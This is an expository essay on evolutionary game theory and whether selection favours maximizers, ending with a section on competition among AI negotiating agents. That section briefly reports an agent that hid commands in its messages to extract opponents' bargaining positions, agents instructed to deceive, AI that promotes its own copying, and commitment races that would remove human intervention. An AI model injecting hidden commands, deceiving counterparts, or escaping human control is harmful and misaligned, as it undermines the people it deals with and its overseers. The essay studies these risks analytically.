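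False beliefs and unusual preferences also differ in what they can achieve. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study players who choose the best reply to a false belief about their opponent's action. In the Cournot duopoly, suppose a firm is convinced that its rival will produce nothing, whatever the rival actually does. The firm produces 6, an accurate rival that knows this produces 3, and the first firm earns 18, as it did when it overrated demand by 3. Neither firm could now earn more with a different belief. The rival would gain nothing by being stubborn too, because the first firm would still produce 6. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium with one stubborn player and one accurate one.

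Such delusions make no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is best whatever a player believes about the other. Heller and Winter show that false beliefs about an opponent leave the possible outcomes unchanged whenever at least one player has a dominant strategy. Unusual preferences can still change the possible outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, two cooperators get 10 each and a lone defector gets 11. If both players, like the managers who aimed for a target profit, regard all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good, neither has a reason to defect on a cooperator.

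### Betting against an overconfident trader

A side bet distinguishes a false belief from an unusual preference. In the earlier example of two traders with the same signal, one visibly overreacted to it by 25% and made $1,125 instead of $1,000.

Suppose that the noise in the signal has the same variance as the share's value. The trader's mistake is then equivalent to believing that the noise has 60 per cent of its true variance. Before the signal arrives, his rival offers to buy tickets from him at 25 cents each. A ticket pays $1 if the signal is wrong by more than one standard deviation of the true noise. The trader thinks the chance of this is 20 per cent, but it is actually 32 per cent. He therefore expects to make 5 cents on each ticket but loses an average of 7. Selling about 1,860 tickets would, on average, lose him the $125 that his overconfidence earned. If he cared only about expected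 profit, he would be willing to sell more, because he would still expect to profit from each ticket.

The overconfident trader is still coherent. An incoherent trader might put the chance of a large error at 20 per cent and the chance of no large error at 70 per cent. A rival could buy a ticket on each outcome from him, for 25 and 72 cents, and be certain to collect $1 for 97 cents. Nobody can lock in a profit this way against the overconfident trader, because his probabilities add up to 100 per cent. He loses on average because his beliefs are inaccurate.

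The side bet offers no gain to offset the error. A trader in the share market can take more from the noise traders if his rival gives way, but the bet is zero-sum, and the rival can refuse any bet that would cost him money. Halpern and colleagues find that committing to coarse preferences brings no advantage in zero-sum games for much the same reason, since the other player has no incentive to respond in a way that helps the person who made the commitment.

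A manager who trades aggressively because he loves large positions would price the tickets correctly, so this bet would not hurt him. Someone could still exploit that love, for instance by overcharging him for the chance to hold a larger position. But he would be getting something he wanted, whereas the overconfident trader wanted only money and was wrong about how to get it.

The advantage of a false belief therefore depends on which bets are available. Options are fairly similar to the tickets, because many of them pay off when prices move a long way. A trader who underestimates his own errors will tend to sell such options too cheaply. A fund that hires an overconfident manager for his effect on rivals would do well to keep him out of the options market.

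### From choosing acts to choosing dispositions

A defender of maximization can concede all this and reply that it has only moved. The argument has four premises.

1. Each agent does what is best by its own preferences and beliefs, and others respond to the type they see. Every pairing of types therefore yields a definite material payoff.
2. Types with higher material payoffs become more common.
3. Once the mix of types has settled, no available type could earn more than those that remain.
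4. An owner who wanted only material payoff, and who could choose the type of the agent acting for him, would also stop changing types only when no other type could earn him more.

Selection therefore leaves the types that such owners would have chosen. In the duopoly, selection among optimists and pessimists leads every firm to overrate demand by 2.4, and two accurate owners choosing their managers' optimism would pick the same figure. Heller and Winter prove a similar equivalence for false beliefs. The outcomes that satisfy a weak version of their equilibrium are exactly those that arise when each accurate owner picks an agent's bias and the agents then play. On this view, competition still produces maximizers of material payoff, but they maximize over dispositions.

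The premises can fail. Two types may have several equilibria between them, so their payoffs are undefined until we specify which one they play. In a small group, a type can spread by hurting others more than itself. The mix of types may never settle, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players only sometimes recognise each other. The outcome also depends on what counts as "available", since the same duopoly leads to different outputs depending on whether firms can differ in optimism or in spite.

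If the manager is not a plain maximizer, it is also unclear why the owner should be one. Selection can act as a maximizing owner because no rival observes it and adjusts. But if other owners could see that a human owner loved size before they hired their own managers, they would expect him to hire an aggressive manager and would choose less optimistic ones. He would then gain from his own bias as well as his manager's.

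Even where the premises hold, the argument does little to help economists predict what firms will do. In the duopoly, profit maximization predicts a price of 4, but the owners' choices lead to a price of 2.4. To predict 2.4, an economist has to know which biases managers can have and how well rivals can see them. Friedman's version of the argument was attractive because it required no such knowledge.

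### Rules that ignore the exceptions

The game theorist Robert Aumann also moves maximization away from the single act, but for a different reason. His *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality* defines act rationality as choosing the best act in each situation, and rule rationality as choosing, for each kind of situation, a rule that works best on the whole, though not necessarily every time. People usually acquire their rules through evolution or learning rather than conscious choice, and often carry them out through an emotion or appetite.

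In the ultimatum game, the best act for someone offered $20 out of $100 is to take it. Responders usually refuse, and Aumann attributes this to the rule "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!", which pride and the desire for revenge enforce. Reputation does not explain the refusals, because the players are strangers in separate rooms who play only once. He thinks the rule serves people well in ordinary life but not in the laboratory. In *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*, Aumann (2025) takes this to reconcile mainstream and behavioural economics, since rules that evolved in natural conditions can work poorly in contrived ones.

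In a talk reported by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann stated his premise about selection: "The rules that don't benefit the users will not survive." Whether optimism benefits the firms in the duopoly depends on the comparison. Each firm earns more by staying optimistic than it would by becoming accurate alone, but both would earn more if neither were optimistic. Aumann's account also needs an independent way to tell which situations are contrived. Without one, its defenders could explain away any harmful rule as a good rule in the wrong setting.

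A rule can be useful on average without any opponent responding to it. A bee that returns to where it has found nectar saves itself a search, whatever other bees know about its habits. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, add that others may see the rule and change their behaviour. They mention craftsmen who refuse to do half a job for half the price because it would be "unprofessional", and shops that reject every late return because it is "against our policy".

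In their main example, two players are equally likely to face either of two games. In both, mutual cooperation gives each player 9, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A lone defector gets 9.5 in the first game, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, and 8.5 in the second. The second is a *stag hunt*, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Players who treat each game separately defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 1. They get at most 9 in the stag hunt, so they average at most 5.

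Now suppose both players visibly follow a rule of treating the two games alike. Defecting on a cooperator in both games would bring an average of 9, the same as cooperating, so mutual cooperation in both games is an equilibrium. If either player visibly starts to distinguish the games, both players defect in both games and get 1. A player who could secretly distinguish them would get 9.5 by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 9 by cooperating in the stag hunt, an average of 9.25. This temptation explains why Heller and Winter find that players treat each game separately in every equilibrium if nobody can see how others group games. They also find that grouping games doesn't raise average payoffs when every game has a constant total payoff, which again fits the lesson of the side bet.

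Maximization does not fully explain the cooperation in this example. If the other player cooperates, a player who groups the games is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so something else has to break the tie and bring the players to the same equilibrium. *Rational Choice and Rule-Following Behavior* argues more generally that rational choice theory can accommodate rules that reduce to maximization, but has no satisfactory account of the rules people use to break ties and to coordinate.

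### Whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a person is rational when she acts on a disposition that is worth having but sometimes leads her to do what is worse for her.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a *constrained maximizer* rather than a *straightforward maximizer* if people could recognise each other's dispositions well enough. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for him given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates in mutually beneficial arrangements when she expects enough others to do the same, even if she could gain by cheating them, but defects against people she expects to defect. Gauthier assumed only that people can judge each other's dispositions more accurately than chance. Programs that can read each other's code might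 meet the recognition condition almost literally.

We can calculate how much better with payoffs used earlier: 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 when only one defects. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for one of her own kind and loses out with probability q. Her average payoff is

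2 + 2rp − 2(1 − r)q,

and a straightforward maximizer's is 2 + 4rq. She does better if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

Successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as being fooled if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. Gauthier's argument, like Frank's, therefore depends on an empirical claim about how well people recognise each other's dispositions.

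Gauthier's constrained maximizer is stranger than Frank's cooperator, who enjoys being fair or would feel guilty about cheating. Someone with those feelings does what she most wants when she cooperates. The constrained maximizer would get more of what she wants by cheating, but Gauthier says she is rational not to. He gives the relocation argument as advice to a reasoning person, who should choose the disposition that serves her best and then regard the acts that express it as rational.

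Derek Parfit rejected that last step because a reason to become a certain kind of person does not by itself give a reason to do everything such a person does. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined that an armed robber breaks into his house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him and has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*, since it is rational for him to take the drug but what he does under its influence is irrational.

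Threats make the objection especially hard to answer. Hirshleifer's angry neighbour deters a theft of 10 because everyone knows that she would spend 3 to punish the thief. If someone steals from her anyway, punishing him raises her loss from 10 to 13 and recovers nothing. It is hard to see why the punishment should be rational merely because the disposition to punish was a good bet beforehand.

Gauthier had once accepted that it could be rational to carry out a failed threat, but he changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A plan passes his revised test if a person who carries it out will still do better than if she had never adopted it. The grateful neighbour's plan passes. She received a favour worth 12 and repays 8, so she is 4 better off than if nobody had trusted her. The angry neighbour's plan fails, because she would have lost only 10 without the threat. The test gives a principled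 reason to honour promises but not threats. It also separates rationality from selection, since vengefulness can spread as long as the threat works often enough, whether or not it is rational to carry it out.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, is about whether people can adopt a useful disposition simply by deciding to. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, you will be paid before the time to drink, whether or not you then drink. You may not arrange a bet or any other outside incentive to make yourself drink. Most people would happily be ill for a day for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking would only make you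 ill. You can foresee this tonight, so Kavka concluded that you cannot form the intention, however much you would gain by having it.

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended *resolute choice*, the capacity to make a plan and keep to it. A *sophisticated* chooser considers only plans that she predicts she will later want to carry out, so she turns down the toxin and the $1 million. A resolute chooser sees that intending to drink and then drinking is better than not intending to drink, so she adopts the plan and treats it as settled. McClennen's argument is pragmatic, since the resolute person gets the money and does not have to pay for devices to bind herself, such as the bet that Schelling's house buyer made.

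Critics reply that this describes a useful ability without showing that the final act is rational. When the resolute person raises the glass, she already has the money and will keep it whether or not she drinks. If she would gain by reconsidering, it is unclear why doing so would be irrational. McClennen could answer that someone who reconsiders at that point was disposed to reconsider all along, and the scan would have shown it. Both sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge an act by itself or as part of the best plan the person could have followed.

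The evolutionary models do not have to settle this, because their agents inherit or learn their dispositions and never have to form an intention at will. Most of these agents also escape Parfit's objection as it applies to preferences. A neighbour who really wants revenge acts rationally by her own preferences when she takes it, even though she ends up poorer. False beliefs are easier to criticize. An optimistic manager acts sensibly given what he believes, but he should not believe it, and the profit it brings his firm is no evidence that it is true.

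### When the survivors do not maximize expected utility

In all these replies, the agents that selection favours remain coherent. A result by the economist Sven von Widekind is harder to reconcile with expected-utility maximization, because the agents in it violate the independence axiom. *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (von Widekind, 2005) starts from the model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, in which everyone sees everyone's preferences and any newcomer may appear. Some games in that model have no stable outcome, but von Widekind shows that every symmetric two-player, two-action game has one if newcomers and residents may also have preferences that do not fit expected utility.

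His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The lone defector's payoff is so large that always cooperating is not the best policy for a whole population. If everyone cooperates with probability x, each person averages

3x² + 10x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 8x − 6x².

This is highest at x = 2/3, where everyone averages 3⅔. Only an outcome with this average can withstand newcomers with a secret handshake.

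Suppose a resident with expected-utility preferences is willing to cooperate two thirds of the time when her opponent does the same. Her expected utility from mixing two actions is a weighted average of her expected utilities from each, so she would always cooperate if cooperating were even slightly better than defecting, and always defect if it were slightly worse. She mixes only if the two are equally good, and then every other mixture is equally good too, including always cooperating.

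This makes her easy to exploit. A newcomer can also cooperate two thirds of the time, and the resident's preferences allow her to respond by always cooperating. The newcomer then averages two thirds of 3 plus a third of 10, or 5⅓, while the resident averages 2. A population of such residents is therefore not stable, because stability requires residents to do at least as well as newcomers in every equilibrium a newcomer might bring about.

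When her opponent cooperates exactly two thirds of the time, von Widekind's resident is equally happy with any chance of cooperating herself from zero to two thirds, but she likes higher chances less. Against any other opponent, she defects. A newcomer who imitates the residents can get at most 3⅔ from them, and one who does anything else gets at most 1. No expected-utility maximizer could have these preferences. Expected utility changes at a constant rate as her chance of cooperating rises, so if it is the same at zero and at two thirds, it must also be the same at one.

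In this example, coherence is a handicap because an expected-utility maximizer can be indifferent among all mixtures or prefer a pure action, but cannot prefer a mixture to both pure actions. A chapter title in von Widekind's *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (2008) refers to the "evolutionary extinction" of expected-utility preferences. The relocation argument still applies one level up, to selection among types, since types spread according to their average material payoff. An owner who maximized expected payoff could choose an agent who did not maximize the expected value of anything.

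The result is narrow. The efficient strategy is a mixture only if one defector and one cooperator together get more than two people who choose the same action. Many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma assume this away, and where it does not hold, expected-utility types can already support a stable outcome. The theorem also covers only visible preferences and two-action games, and it shows that a stable population exists without showing that selection would lead to it.

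The resident's preferences are also very sensitive to small differences in behaviour. She defects against someone who cooperates 66 per cent of the time instead of two thirds, and she would need a long record of that person's behaviour to tell the difference. If people made small mistakes or misjudged each other slightly, such residents would mostly defect. This problem applies to the particular preferences in the example. More robust ones might exist, but the theorem does not provide them.

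The preferences also do not resemble those that psychologists and economists proposed to explain choices like the ones in Allais's example. Some of those theories let people give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. Von Widekind points out that a person who does this may refuse to randomize, and then two people of the same type may have no equilibrium in which they behave alike. He therefore had to exclude the risk-averse version of such preferences, although he thought it would probably be the more interesting case.

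A defender of expected utility could still say that the resident cares about the chance she took of being exploited, as well as about what happened. If each probability of cooperating counts as a separate outcome with its own value, her choices maximize expected utility again. But the same redescription would work for the people in Allais's example and for nearly any other pattern of choice. It protects the theory by giving up the independence axiom's restrictions on how people may rank gambles over money, offspring or anything else that selection acts on.

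## Competition among AI agents

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or firm, for instance by buying goods, trading shares or negotiating a contract. Many now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The theory of commitment could fit AI agents better than it fits people, because developers choose an agent's disposition and could publish the code behind it. If other agents give way to one that visibly cannot compromise, competition might spread uncompromising agents even though they make everyone poorer.

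### A stubborn negotiator

Suppose AI agents meet in pairs to divide 6 units. Two flexible agents get 3 each. A stubborn agent insists on 5, and a flexible agent that recognizes the other as stubborn accepts the remaining 1 because it would otherwise get nothing. Two stubborn agents never agree, so both get 0.

If every agent can recognize stubbornness and a share s of the agents are stubborn, a stubborn agent averages 5(1 − s) and a flexible one averages 3 − 2s. Stubborn agents therefore spread until they make up two thirds of the population. At that point, 44 per cent of negotiations end without a deal. Both types average 1.67, compared with 3 when every agent was flexible.

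Now suppose a flexible agent recognizes a stubborn one only with probability p. When it fails to, it holds out for an even split and neither agent gets anything. A lone stubborn agent then averages 5p, which exceeds the 3 that flexible agents get from each other only if p is above 0.6. At p = 0.7, the stubborn share levels off at about 42 per cent, and both types average 2.04.

For stubborn agents to spread in a real market, people would have to adopt the agents that earn the most. Other agents would have to recognize stubbornness and respond by giving way. It would also have to be hard for flexible agents to pass as stubborn and for stubborn agents to become flexible unnoticed.

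### Whether users choose the agents that earn most

People often choose a model by its leaderboard rank. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboard sites in April 2026 concerned interactions between multiple agents. Someone who relies on these rankings is choosing a model that is good at programming or mathematics, but it may not be good at negotiating.

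An agent's past earnings can also mislead a buyer if market conditions change. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of negotiating software against one another in a simulated freight market. Carriers and shippers bargained over prices, and a matching procedure then chose which deals went ahead. No design did best in every condition. One carrier agent, which had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it won a match only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent in a balanced market.

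The researchers all work at a freight-technology company's AI lab, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they report failures of their own designs. When they retrained the same kind of agent against rivals, it found a match more than 91 per cent of the time in every condition. On the shipper side, however, it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions, because some of its inputs had different values in training and in use. Poor engineering can therefore outweigh any advantage from an agent's disposition.

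### Whether other agents can recognize a disposition

The Agent2Agent Protocol is an emerging standard for communication between AI agents. According to Ao and Wu, it requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with information such as its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card does not certify any limit on the agent's behavior, so a counterpart could learn from it who supplies the agent and what the agent can do, but not whether it would reject an offer of 2 out of 6. Two agents with the same provider and version may also be following very different private instructions.

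Agents can also use less direct clues. Ao and Wu cite studies in which different AI models write in recognizable styles, so an agent can sometimes guess which model it is dealing with. Agents may learn more from repeated dealings. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite theoretical results in which, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to know one another's goals.

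If agents could read each other's code, many dispositions would be visible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 short programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

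With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier for mimics, 88 per cent accuracy would give cooperators the advantage once they made up about 16 per cent of the population, if the models judged cooperative and uncooperative programs equally well. But the programs were short and had explicit rules, whereas an LLM's disposition depends on billions of parameters and on instructions that its user usually keeps private.

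Transparency can also be a weakness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents that then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. The agent with the best overall results prepared thoroughly and had safeguards against opponents discovering its plans. Both gained by knowing more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them, whereas an agent that relies on commitment needs its opponents to know what it will do.

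### Whether they give way

The same competition offers some evidence that toughness works on AI agents. Vaccaro and colleagues used another language model to rate how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often but got less from them. Dominant agents got more from their deals, and the researchers found no significant effect of dominance on how often they reached one, as we would expect if their opponents conceded.

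Other explanations are possible. Dominant agents also asked more direct questions, which may have given them useful information, and people who wrote forceful instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which may concede unusually easily. No agent had proof that its opponent could not compromise.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In one version, the models changed partners every round and saw how each new partner had behaved before. They defected against most partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. An agent gains little from a reputation for cooperation if others respond this way.

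An opponent may also respond to stubbornness by leaving. In the freight market, a carrier got no business if it reached no deal or if the shippers it had agreed with preferred other carriers. Suppose a flexible agent in the example above could leave a stubborn one for a flexible partner, but switching reduced its payoff by 1. It would earn 2 by leaving and 1 by giving in, so it would leave, and the stubborn agent would get nothing.

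### Whether an agent can fake its disposition or change it

A flexible agent that convinced others it was stubborn would do better than a stubborn one. Both would get 5 from flexible agents, but the mimic could accept 1 from a stubborn agent instead of getting 0. Such mimicry is easy for an AI agent, since a user can add a sentence to its instructions telling it to claim that it has no authority to compromise.

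A user can also change an agent's real instructions at any time. In another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, pairs of agents played ten rounds, writing a new program for each round after the first with access to their opponent's previous one. From the second round on, about 90 per cent of the new programs showed some reaction to what the opponent had done. Only the agents told to deceive their opponents when it helped often wrote code meant to mislead, and they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. An agent that had read its opponent's last program could not be sure of the next one, although the programs themselves could read each other's current code before choosing a move.

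Outside enforcement would make an agent's character less important. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language models that agree on contracts before they play. Software enforces some of the contracts automatically, while a judge interprets others, written in ordinary language, when they are carried out. Such enforcement can make an agent keep a promise it would otherwise break. However, ordinary language can be ambiguous, so a contract written in it may bind an agent less firmly than it seems to.

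### Commitments that depend on the other program

The stubborn agent makes the same demand of everyone, but a program that could read its opponent's code might commit to a demand that depends on that code. For example, it could accept an even split with an exact copy of itself and demand 5 from every other program. It would then get 3 from each copy, 5 from each flexible agent and nothing from a stubborn one.

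Once nearly all agents run this program, they earn 3 each. A flexible newcomer earns only 1 and a stubborn newcomer earns 0, so neither can spread. The program can also enter the population in which two thirds of agents are stubborn, because it does as well as a stubborn agent against the two existing types and earns 3 instead of 0 when it meets a copy of itself. This is another example of the secret handshake, and it returns the average payoff to 3, its level before the stubborn agents spread.

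Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory, called *program equilibrium*, in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that Tennenholtz proved such programs can support any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. For example, two players can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if both submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

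Cooperation that depends on exact copying is fragile. Suppose half of the bargaining agents run one version of the program above and half run another that differs only in a comment. Each version treats the other as a different program and demands 5, so the two versions never reach a deal with each other and every agent averages 1.5. Other researchers have proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

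A program can instead simulate its opponent by running the opponent's code. A design by Caspar Oesterheld cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated program cooperates outright. Every program up the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

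If two programs get 4 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 6, a program that always defects gets 2 + 4ε against this design. At ε = 0.1 that is 2.4, while a program that cooperates gets 4. Defecting yields less than cooperating as long as ε is below one half. The design also treats two programs the same way if they behave the same, even if their code differs.

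The design breaks down with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then support any achievable payoffs in which every player does strictly better than the minimum the others could impose. They also prove that without the shared random numbers, programs of this kind cannot support all the payoffs on Tennenholtz's list.

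All of this requires agents to show each other their full code and to run it unchanged. An Agent Card provides neither.

### Commitment races

In the bargaining example, agents that can choose their commitments each want to commit first, because once one has visibly committed to demanding 5, the other does best to accept 1. If both rush to make this commitment before learning what the other has done, they both get nothing, like Schelling's bargainers who negotiate by letter.

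*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a "commitment race", a term from Kokotajlo (2019). It adds that a commitment made through an AI agent may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control. A government that wanted others to believe its threats might remove its own power to cancel them. A race would also leave less time to notice that a commitment was a mistake.

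The danger depends on the kind of commitment available. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those that need several parties' consent, and unconditional commitments from conditional ones. A demand for 5 whatever happens is unconditional, and an agent can make it alone. Neither side gains by rushing to sign a contract that takes effect only when both have signed. Programs that read each other before acting can also avoid a clash, as long as none of them ignores what it reads.

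Another approach is to reduce the damage when agents fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies how agents could do this when they can condition their choices on each other's inner workings. For instance, two programs that both insist on 5 units might each contain a clause that gives both of them half a unit instead of 0 if they clash.

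Such a clause would benefit agents that have already settled on their demands, but it could backfire if demands are still evolving. In the example, raising the payoff from a clash from 0 to 0.5 increases the stubborn share from two thirds to 80 per cent and lowers the average payoff from 1.67 to 1.4. The clause is therefore safe only if it doesn't make agents tougher.

Commitment races remain a theoretical worry because they require agents that can quickly make binding commitments and prove that they have made them, and the Agent2Agent Protocol does not yet include a way to prove this.

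### An AI agent that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu study a commitment that looks much more benign. In their model, people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does whatever its user would want. Each can see which AI the other person has chosen but not the other person's preferences.

Some people are selfish. The others are *conditional cooperators*, who value mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they think the other person probably will. In Ao and Wu's example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A conditional cooperator gets additional satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so she is willing to cooperate if the other person is at least 50% likely to do so.

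Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Without the moral AI, they defect like everyone else because a stranger is probably selfish, so everyone earns 1.

A conditional cooperator who uses the moral AI no longer has to convince others of her intentions, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with her. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, but in equilibrium 70 per cent of conditional cooperators do. The other conditional cooperators keep an unconstrained AI, cooperating with users of the moral AI and defecting against everyone else. If all conditional cooperators chose the moral AI, only selfish people would have unconstrained AIs, and any conditional cooperator would do better to switch back.

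| | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Anyone, if the moral AI does not exist | 1.00 |
| Conditional cooperator with the moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish person | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain most, because they can defect against people whose AI cannot defect in return. Conditional cooperators earn about 1.31 on average. If types that earn more become more common, the conditional cooperators' share of the population falls, and so does demand for the moral AI. When only one person in six is a conditional cooperator, nobody chooses the moral AI and everyone earns 1 again. Without the moral AI, 40 per cent of people would still have been conditional cooperators.

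Ao and Wu then relax three assumptions. If people can see only half of the time which AI the other person uses, the moral AI is less useful and goes out of use earlier, when a third of the population are still conditional cooperators. More of them remain because poorer visibility leaves less of their goodwill open to exploitation.

Suppose the moral AI fails to bind its users one time in five, leaving them free to defect. Others still find it worthwhile to cooperate with these users, who lose less to selfish people and occasionally gain by defecting. People therefore keep using the moral AI until the share of conditional cooperators falls to one in seven.

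The third change lets people refuse to deal with each other. Everyone may then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone without it, and all earn 3. But worse outcomes are also possible. If a refusal leaves both people with 0.5, conditional cooperators may all choose the moral AI and refuse anyone without it, while selfish people keep unconstrained AIs and deal with one another. When one person in ten is a conditional cooperator, conditional cooperators then average 0.75 and selfish people 0.95. Selection against conditional cooperators can therefore continue even when they are too rare for anyone to use the moral AI in the basic model.

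The model's main weakness is that its moral AI is so limited that it cooperates even with someone who is about to exploit its user. A program that cooperated only with others like itself would give its user the same credibility without the losses, and selfish people would have to use one too to get anyone to cooperate with them. The model also assumes that human preferences change while the two kinds of AI stay the same. In practice, developers release new AI systems every few months, much faster than the mix of human preferences is likely to change.

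Ao and Wu compare their result with a 2023 argument by Dan Hendrycks. In their summary, he argued that AIs with few constraints have a competitive advantage, because they can behave responsibly when it is useful without giving up other profitable actions. This applies the argument from competition to AI, and it counts only the direct effect of a constraint. Ao and Wu also count the indirect effect, which is how others respond to the constraint, and find that this can make a constraint worth having. The constrained AI still disappears eventually, because it enriches the people who exploit its users.

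A 2024 paper by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Ao and Wu also summarize, models AI inside self-replicating machines. An AI that promotes its own copying can spread at the expense of useful production, especially if people cannot see clearly what it is doing. Transparency helps in that model by holding harmful AI in check. In Ao and Wu's basic model, however, transparency makes the moral AI more attractive, which lets cooperative preferences erode further.

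### Simulated selection among current models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept moving to whichever model earned most. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of the replicator equation. The table shows the models' payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent when everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the games | Equal mix of models | After selection |
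|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can act for players who choose to use it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% | 100% |

With no added rule, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and disappeared under selection. With any of the three added rules, selection made cooperation more common.

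The researchers had told every model to maximize its own points, and the models' written reasoning referred mostly to self-interest. This means the survivors cooperated because the new rules let them earn more points that way. The experiment is good evidence that competition removes agents that are kind regardless of how others treat them. It is much weaker evidence about commitment, because without the added rules no model could see another's disposition before choosing.

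Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner come closer to testing dispositions. They instructed some copies of one model, Kimi K2, to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting opponents, and others to do so using deception where useful. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can grab coins that are worth more to their opponent, the agents told only to maximize their payoff took over from every starting mix.

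The honest agents may have succeeded because a good cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to write. "Start by cooperating, then copy the opponent" takes a few lines of code, whereas a comparable rule for the Coin Game must track positions and coins. The simulations are also based on ten runs for each pairing of agents, so small errors in the average payoffs could change which population survives.

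### Agents that learn from one another

Learning agents can respond to another agent's disposition without seeing it. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of agents that adjusted their strategies over many repeated games. A selfish learner adopts any small change that raises its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total payoff when the two agents are earning about the same, and to close the gap when they are not.

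In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 per cent of runs. When a selfish learner was paired with a fairness-minded one, they nearly always cooperated. The fairness-minded learner occasionally cooperates at first, even though this lowers its own score. It then finds a strategy that rewards cooperation, and the selfish learner learns that it scores higher by cooperating.

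Selfish learning wins when agents can change how they learn as quickly as they change their strategies, but fairness-minded learners invade when how agents learn changes more slowly. Their early generosity takes time to benefit them, so a developer who replaced an agent after a few poor results might discard the better design.

Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan have studied how users can exploit this kind of learning by giving their own agents false goals. Suppose each firm in the Cournot duopoly uses an agent that learns which output maximizes profit, based on demand figures from its owner. An owner who overstates demand can then gain as the optimistic firm did, because the rival's agent learns to produce less. If both overstate it, each earns less than if both had reported it accurately.

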